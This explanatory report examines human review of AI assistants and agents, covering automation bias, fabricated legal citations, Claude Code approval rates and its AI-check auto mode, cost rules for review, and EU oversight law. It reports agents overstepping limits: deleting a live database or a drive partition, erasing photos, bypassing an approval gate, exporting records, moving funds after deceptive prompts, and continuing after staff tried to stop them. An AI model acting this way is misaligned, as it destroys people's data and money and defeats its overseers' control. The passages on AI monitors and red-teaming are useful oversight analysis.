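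The choice of participants also affects the result. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited online workers for tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that did not find it tested experts on work similar to their own jobs. The survey suggests that many participants had no incentive to review the advice properly. That is encouraging for hospitals, but a clerk who approves 300 refunds a day and never learns the outcome may have more in common with the online workers.

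### Fabricated citations in court

Fabricated citations have reached courts in many countries, even though lawyers can look up every case they cite and have strong reasons to check their work. They sign what they file, and an opponent will be looking for mistakes.

Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, started a database of these cases in April 2025. It held 2,334 by the time of an interview published on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). He logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200, though courts may take months to deal with a filing and some decisions reach the database late.

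Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools. If he is right, lawyers may be checking no more carefully than before and have fewer fabrications to catch.

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database can't show what share of AI fabrications lawyers catch. It covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone relied on fabricated material, plus a few where AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. Nobody knows how many filings involved AI, or how many invented cases lawyers deleted before filing. The total also includes cases involving people who represented themselves and may not have known how to check a citation. Charlotin doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

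Scientific papers allow a more systematic count, because researchers can search for every reference. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from 2025 and other years. It conservatively estimates that 146,932 citations in 2025 were fabricated, and finds that preprint moderation and journal publication caught only a fraction of such errors. Peer reviewers are supposed to judge a paper's argument, and few have time to look up every reference.

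### Leiske v. Kidd

In a 2026 Delaware case, AI fabrications got past a lawyer who knew the risk. On 22 January, the plaintiffs in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a dispute over legal fees, filed a brief that their lawyer had revised with a generative AI tool. Five days later, the other side reported that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented legal propositions.

The plaintiffs' lawyer filed a correction the next day that removed the quotation marks around erroneous statements of law but left the inaccurate descriptions of the cases. One of the cited cases was real, so a reviewer who only checked that it existed would have passed the citation, but the case concerned the use of company funds for personal benefit and did not contain the principle the brief took from it.

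The lawyer at first blamed an oversight in a paralegal's review. The judge rejected that explanation in an order of 1 July, *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al* (Will, 2026), because the duty to make reasonable inquiries before filing is "nondelegable". The judge added that counsel "cannot discharge those obligations by relying on a paralegal".

On 13 November the judge ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 personally. According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and was leading its trial of the tool. The firm required an experienced lawyer to review AI output, and more than 200 employees had completed its training on AI ethics. He gave the citation check to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, then filed the brief without verifying the cases himself or rechecking the citations after their review. The judge treated the firm's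 precautions as exceptional circumstances and did not penalise it.

The professional duty determined who was to blame, but it did not ensure that anyone read the cases. Three people helped prepare the brief, and each could assume that one of the others had read or would read the sources. Psychologists call the tendency to do less when others could act *diffusion of responsibility*. The $2,500 penalty came almost ten months after the filing and was modest for a partner at a large law firm. His clients also won the dispute despite the fabrications.

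The most effective reviewers were the opposing lawyers, who had the brief, access to the cases and a strong incentive to find mistakes, but most organisations have no comparable reviewer.

The result partly supports Green's worry about blame, because the firm's policy and training protected the firm and left one person to bear the penalty. But he was senior enough to delay the filing or check the cases himself, unlike a junior employee whom a system had set up to fail.

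### What approval rates can tell us

People usually review an AI agent's actions by approving or refusing its requests for permission. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has traditionally asked its user before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97% by August.

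A high approval rate can mean that the agent makes good proposals or that people approve them carelessly. Suppose one refund in 200 is wrong and clerks never reject a correct one. A clerk who catches every error approves 99.5% of refunds, while one who catches only one error in seven approves about 99.9%. A manager would struggle to notice that difference in a monthly report.

To compare reviewers, an organisation has to know which of the requests they review are bad. Anthropic ensured this in a coding study of its own product with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it.

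The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They rejected about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though people who click quickly without reading also get through more requests, which could account for some of the decline. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk. Developers protecting their own data might be more careful, but they would also see dangerous commands much less often.

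Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. They probably read plans more closely because plans describe in ordinary language what the user is about to get, and there are far fewer of them than commands. However, users may reject many plans out of preference and not because they have found an error.

### From approving to interrupting

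As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions one by one and interrupt the agent more often, according to an Anthropic study published in February 2026 and reported by Blockchain News. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and this rises above 40% by their 750th session. Interruptions rise from about 5% of turns to about 9% over the same period.

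Experienced users may therefore be supervising differently, letting the agent work while they watch for signs of trouble. That could be a better use of attention than reading dozens of routine commands. But Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that manual approval was the default setting, so some of the change may come from users changing the settings to suit their preferences. People who reach 750 sessions also liked the agent enough to keep using it, and they may have trusted it more from the start.

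The interruption rate has the same weakness as the approval rate. It measures how often users stepped in, but not whether they had a good reason or acted in time. Interrupting works well when an agent has spent ten minutes on the wrong approach, but PocketOS's agent deleted a live database in nine seconds. A user watching the screen would probably still have been reading the command when the deletion finished.

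### Can another AI system check instead?

An AI reviewer doesn't get bored, and it can read every command. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made *auto mode* the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. In this mode a second AI system checks the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, without asking the user about each one.

Anthropic gave this check the same dangerous commands it had shown the 1,053 testers, and the check blocked 89% of them. The published totals make it possible to work out how far the two kinds of reviewer overlapped:

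| | AI check blocked the command | AI check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both the testers and the AI check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the AI check alone. If the testers' judgement had been independent of the AI's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it allowed. The commands the AI missed were apparently harder than average for people to catch too, so adding an inattentive person to a good automated check helped very little.

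Anthropic was testing its own product and compared it with people clicking through requests, which is a low standard. It also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

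The AI check also makes mistakes. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The safety company Apollo Research later attacked the check with artificial examples and helped Anthropic strengthen it, which reduced the miss rate on those examples from 12% to 7%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Examining one such change carefully is a very different job from reviewing dozens of requests in a test.

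An AI reviewer can share the weaknesses of the system it reviews, as the AI manager of Anthropic's office shop did. If two independent reviewers each miss 10% of errors, only 1% get past both. But if both reviewers are the same model with the same blind spots, the second may catch nothing that the first missed. An AI reviewer also needs the relevant facts, such as an order date, as much as a human clerk does.

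## Where should human review sit in each role?

Reviewers can't check everything carefully, so an organisation has to decide what they should check. If the furniture retailer's clerks read every answer its assistant gave, they would have no time left to check refunds.

### What one review is worth

Reviewing an item before it goes out pays when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the item is wrong, *d* is the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* is the loss that catching it avoids, and *c* is the cost of the review, including any delay.

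Suppose 2% of the assistant's output is wrong, a clerk catches 60% of errors, and each review costs £3. Reviewing a £900 refund saves £10.80 on average (0.02 × 0.6 × £900), while reviewing an answer whose error would cost £5 saves £0.06. Review is worth doing only when an error would cost more than £250.

Stopping a payment can save less than its full amount. If the customer returns the sofa and the retailer resells it for £500, stopping the refund saves only £400, and the review is worth £4.80.

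The result also depends heavily on *d*, which few organisations measure. Anthropic's paid testers rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the clerk caught errors at that rate, reviewing a £900 refund would be worth about £2.45, less than it costs. The retailer can estimate *d* by adding deliberately wrong refunds to the queue and cancelling any the clerk approves. If she catches 30 out of 50, her true rate is probably between 46% and 74%. It may be lower on an ordinary day, because the planted errors make mistakes more common, which keeps her alert.

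### Where the rule misleads

The rule applies to each item separately, so it understates the value of finding an error that will repeat. Suppose the assistant answers 10,000 customers from one returns page, which has a 3% chance of being wrong. A wrong page would cost £50,000 at £5 a customer, so a check that catches 60% of errors is worth £900. Reading all 10,000 answers would cost £30,000.

Average losses can understate the value of human review when an error is rare but very expensive. Suppose one in 100,000 of a coding agent's commands wrongly deletes a live database, at a cost of £200,000, and human review would catch 60% of these commands. Reviewing a command then saves £1.20 on average, less than the £3 the review costs. The review may still be worthwhile, because a small company might not survive the deletion. The company also can't know that the rate is one in 100,000. After 10,000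 commands without a disaster, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, and each review would then save £36 on average.

The average also doesn't show which commands are dangerous. If only one command in 1,000 can delete anything, then one in 100 of those commands is a mistake, and reviewing each command that can delete is worth £1,200. Reviewing the other 999 doesn't prevent any mistaken deletions.

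The rule can also go wrong if the organisation counts only its own losses. When the assistant wrongly refuses a £900 refund, the customer loses the money and the retailer keeps it, so the retailer's own *L* is negative. According to Ashfords, an AI agent can harm consumers by applying refund policies too narrowly, discouraging cancellations or failing to identify vulnerable customers. If the retailer sends only approved refunds to its clerks, they will never catch wrongful refusals. The retailer should include customers' and outsiders' losses in *L* and send its clerks some refusals too.

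### Informing: check the sources and sample the answers

In the informing role, most review should happen before anyone asks a question. Someone who knows the returns policy should approve each page the assistant can retrieve, remove old versions, and check the page again whenever the policy changes. Each page needs a named owner, or nobody may notice that a Christmas promotion has ended.

The assistant can leave out a condition or invent one even when the pages it draws on are correct. Checking a sample of answers finds these errors more cheaply than reading every answer. If 2% of answers are wrong and a reviewer catches 60% of the errors she reads, she has about a 95% chance of catching at least one in a random sample of 250 answers, which would cost £750 to review.

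A random sample reveals little about uncommon topics. If 1% of questions are about mattresses and the assistant gets every one wrong, a sample of 250 will contain only two or three of those errors. The retailer should take extra samples from subjects where errors do the most harm, such as deadlines, and after any change to the model or its instructions. It also needs to contact customers who received a wrong answer, because correcting the returns page on day 25 doesn't help a customer who still believes she has until day 60.

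Some answers are worth reviewing individually. If a consultancy sends a single report to a government, an error in it can't average out over thousands of small queries, and the harm from an invented reference may far outweigh the hour it takes to check the sources.

### Representing: decide which promises the system can make

It is better for a retailer to decide in advance what its chat assistant can commit it to, and to pass other requests to staff, than to review every message before it goes out. Reviewing every message would make the assistant useless, because customers would wait minutes for each reply.

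The retailer might let its assistant promise a refund only when the order system shows that the customer is within 30 days. Ordinary software would check the date and insert approved wording with the amount and deadline. For a request on day 45, the assistant would reply that only staff can decide, and pass the conversation to them. These requests are few, and the assistant is much more likely to get them wrong. If it would wrongly grant 20% of them at a loss of £400 each, having a clerk decide prevents an average loss of £48 per request, even if she catches only 60% of the mistakes.

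The model can still write an unauthorised promise in its own words. A program can hold back messages that contain phrases such as "we will refund" when the order system has no matching approval. It will miss some promises, because even "You're all set!" can be one, depending on the conversation. A notice beside the chat saying that only staff can approve late refunds helps with some of those it misses.

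The staff who take over need authority to approve requests as well as refuse them. If a clerk can only repeat the 30-day rule, the customer gains nothing by waiting for one. Reviewers also need authority when companies deal with each other. Ashfords give the example of a procurement assistant that usefully compares suppliers' terms but then starts accepting amendments or sending notices under existing contracts. A company could let the assistant draft these documents and require a manager with signing authority to send them.

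### Acting: put gates before large or irreversible steps

In the acting role, a person should approve any large or irreversible step before the system takes it. These steps include payments, deletions and sending data outside the organisation, which cannot be undone. Wang and colleagues describe an agent at a financial services firm that exported 45,000 customer records after receiving a request worded like routine administration. The export needed no approval, and the system logged it only after the data had left.

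According to Wang and colleagues, a gate can fail because the agent skips it or because it doesn't cover the one operation that matters. It can also fail if reviewers start approving everything. An agent using an employee's access may bypass the gate, as Kiro did at Amazon, so the agent should have its own account, which never counts as an approver. The payment or hosting system should enforce the gate regardless of the agent's instructions. Before launch, the retailer can test the gate by having the assistant attempt a forbidden refund in a copy of the system.

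Technical limits can replace much of this review. Suppose three quarters of the retailer's wrong refunds are made after day 30. If its payment system rejects every refund after that day, the error rate among the rest falls from 2% to about 0.5%. Reviewing a £900 refund is then worth £2.70, slightly less than the review costs. The retailer could stop reviewing routine refunds below £1,000 and have its clerks focus on the requests that the date check blocked, including the one from the customer whose sofa arrived three weeks late.

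| Limit | How the retailer might use it | What people still have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow credential | The assistant's key can only refund an order to the card that paid for it | Deal with customers whose card has expired |
| Date check | The payment system rejects refunds after day 30 | Decide on exceptions |
| Spending cap | Anything above £1,000 per order or £20,000 a day needs approval | Approve large refunds, and find out why the daily total is high |
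| Delay | Refunds wait 24 hours before leaving | Look through the list and cancel mistakes |
| Separate backup | Copies of the order records sit in an account the assistant can't reach | Decide when to restore them, and re-enter anything newer |

A cap has to apply to the total refunded on each order, or the assistant could send £1,800 as two payments of £900. The daily cap limits the losses if the assistant gets stuck in a loop and refunds hundreds of sofas overnight.

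A delay is useful only if somebody checks the queued instructions before they run. Wang and colleagues report that an attacker used deceptive prompts to make an AI trading agent move funds. The instructions were queued, but nobody saw them until about $106,200 in cryptocurrency had left the wallet.

Whether people can undo an agent's action also depends on what the agent leaves intact. When a user asked Google's Antigravity coding agent to clear one project's cache, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. An undo button can't restore permanently deleted files, so the deployer has to deny the agent commands that delete files permanently.

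### What reviewers and customers need

A clerk approving a refund needs to see the order and delivery dates, the amount, the recipient, the relevant line of the policy, and what will happen if she agrees. These facts should come from the retailer's own records, because the assistant's summary may contain the error she is looking for. One agent user surveyed by Mittal and colleagues had learned to check the actual code changes instead of trusting the agent's account of them. A user who asked Claude Cowork, an Anthropic agent, to tidy a desktop could not see which files it was removing, and a folder with about 15 years of family photographs disappeared.

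More information doesn't always help a reviewer. Mittal and colleagues point out that raw logs list an agent's actions in order, but the user has to work out how each one relates to the task. They suggest showing a preview of the whole job beforehand, grouping actions by goal while the agent works, and providing evidence such as screenshots afterwards. For a refund, the preview could be one line: "Pay £900 to the card ending 4417; order delivered 45 days ago; limit 30 days."

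The clerk must also be able to reject or change the refund as easily as she can approve it, and to stop the assistant. A reliable stop control withdraws the assistant's credentials, so its next request fails whatever the model writes. Typing "stop" into the chat isn't enough, because the assistant may carry on. An Australian telecoms company's incident-management bot kept sending technicians out by mistake while staff were trying to stop it.

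The log should make it possible to reconstruct a bad refund without asking the assistant what happened. For each one it should record:

- the customer's request, the pages the assistant retrieved, and the versions of the model and instructions in use;
- each request to a tool and the reply that came back;
- who approved the refund, what was on the screen, and how long they looked at it;
- how many steps the assistant had taken since a person was last involved;
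- whether anyone could reverse the result, and who bore the loss.

The assistant must not be able to edit this log. Ashfords also advise businesses to keep records of tests, complaints, incidents and prompt changes, since a regulator may want proof that the company used its controls. The IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, similarly says that an organisational chart doesn't prove anyone was supervising the system. A company needs to be able to name the reviewer and show what decisions they could make, what triggered their involvement, and where they could refer a problem.

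Customers also need a way to reach a person. The option should be visible throughout the conversation, and software should automatically transfer customers who dispute an answer or ask the same question repeatedly. The person who takes over should receive the transcript and have the power to change the outcome. If nobody is available until Monday, the retailer should treat the date of the request as the date of the return, so that a customer who asks on day 29 doesn't lose her refund while waiting.

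Outsiders can't use a chat button inside somebody else's account. The gym member who lost a place on a waiting list, for example, needed a contact at the gym who could restore it. If an agent can affect people who aren't the deployer's customers, the deployer should publish an address where they can report problems.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. Some of these are regulated products or safety components of them. Others are for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, in areas such as employment, education, policing and access to essential services. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that this list is exhaustive, though the Commission can amend it under certain conditions.

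The furniture retailer's returns assistant isn't on the list, but AI that the retailer uses to score customers who apply to pay for a sofa in instalments, or to filter job applications, normally is. Adding a human reviewer doesn't take a listed system out of the high-risk category. A provider can claim an exemption for some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people. The draft also treats linked AI agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company can't avoid the rules by splitting a decision among several agents.

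The oversight duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that took effect six days earlier postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives missing technical standards as one reason for the delay.

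Article 14 covers the design of the system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output;
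- interrupt it so that it halts "in a safe state".

The requirement that people can stop a system safely is harder to meet for an agent than for a system that only gives advice. If someone stops a refund agent after it has paid a customer but before it has recorded the payment, a clerk may pay the customer again. For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

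Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (European Commission, *Article 26*). The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may present a serious enough risk, and tell people when the system helps to make decisions about them. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. Six months could be too short for an ordinary commercial dispute, since customers in England generally have six years to sue for breach of contract.

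*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Awareness alone is a weak safeguard; the Delaware lawyer who filed invented citations chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. Article 26 helps a little by requiring "support" for reviewers, but it does not limit how many decisions one person may have to approve in an hour.

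Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies and isn't limited to a list of uses. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may make such a decision if a contract requires it, the law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

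A token reviewer may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. It is less clear whether refusing a £900 refund is significant enough to count. In the UK, according to Ashfords, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 gives organisations more scope to fully automate decisions that don't use sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about the decision, let them challenge it and offer meaningful human intervention.

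Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. It advises organisations to limit an agent's access and autonomy from the start, and to require human approval at significant points, such as before irreversible actions. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works. The framework is closer to what the furniture retailer needs than the EU's list of high-risk uses, but it is voluntary.

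These rules leave out many of the failures that cost businesses money. A system that uses accounts to assess the creditworthiness of companies, and not of individuals, is not high-risk under the Commission's draft and generally falls outside Article 22. The same is usually true of an agent that buys stock from suppliers or maintains a company's database. In these cases the organisation may have duties under contracts, consumer law or industry rules, but it largely decides for itself where to put human review.

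### Does approval defeat the purpose of an agent?

Wagman argues that an agent that needs approval for every purchase is just a faster checkout button. A Reddit user paraphrased by Mittal and colleagues similarly complained about "babysitting" an agent that strayed from instructions so often that supervising it took several times longer than doing the work.

Human review can cost more than it saves if the agent has to stop for approval at every step. Suppose a refund takes 49 lookups and one £900 payment. Approving all 50 steps at 20p each would cost £10. If so much clicking also reduced the clerk's catch rate to 13.6%, her review of the payment would prevent an average loss of only £2.45. One careful review of the payment alone would cost £3 and, at a catch rate of 60%, prevent an average loss of £10.80.

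This is a good reason to remove approvals from lookups, but not from the payment. Participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey rated asking permission too often at only 1.93 out of 5 for severity, one of the lowest scores. An unnecessary question is annoying, but the user can answer it and continue.

Wagman's own proposal keeps some of these stops before irreversible steps, since a mandate can require the agent to ask before buying anything non-refundable. ChatGPT Wallet has the shopper approve every purchase, which makes sense for a £900 sofa, but someone who buys the same £4 groceries every week could safely approve them once, with a monthly limit.

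It is hard to decide which steps are consequential. The agent shouldn't decide this for itself, because it may guess wrong, as PocketOS's agent did when it assumed its deletion would affect only a test environment. The deployer can classify steps by what the tool can do, and require approval for any tool it hasn't classified. Some steps that look harmless will still combine to cause harm, as when an agent reads a customer's address in one system and puts it in an email sent from another. Human review of outgoing email would catch that, provided the reviewer can see where the address came from.

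A deployer can relax some approval requirements as evidence accumulates. After checking several thousand refunds, the retailer can tell whether the error rate has fallen and, if it has, raise its approval threshold. Running the same number of commands without deleting a database is much weaker evidence, because a disaster that happens once in 100,000 commands would probably not have happened yet.
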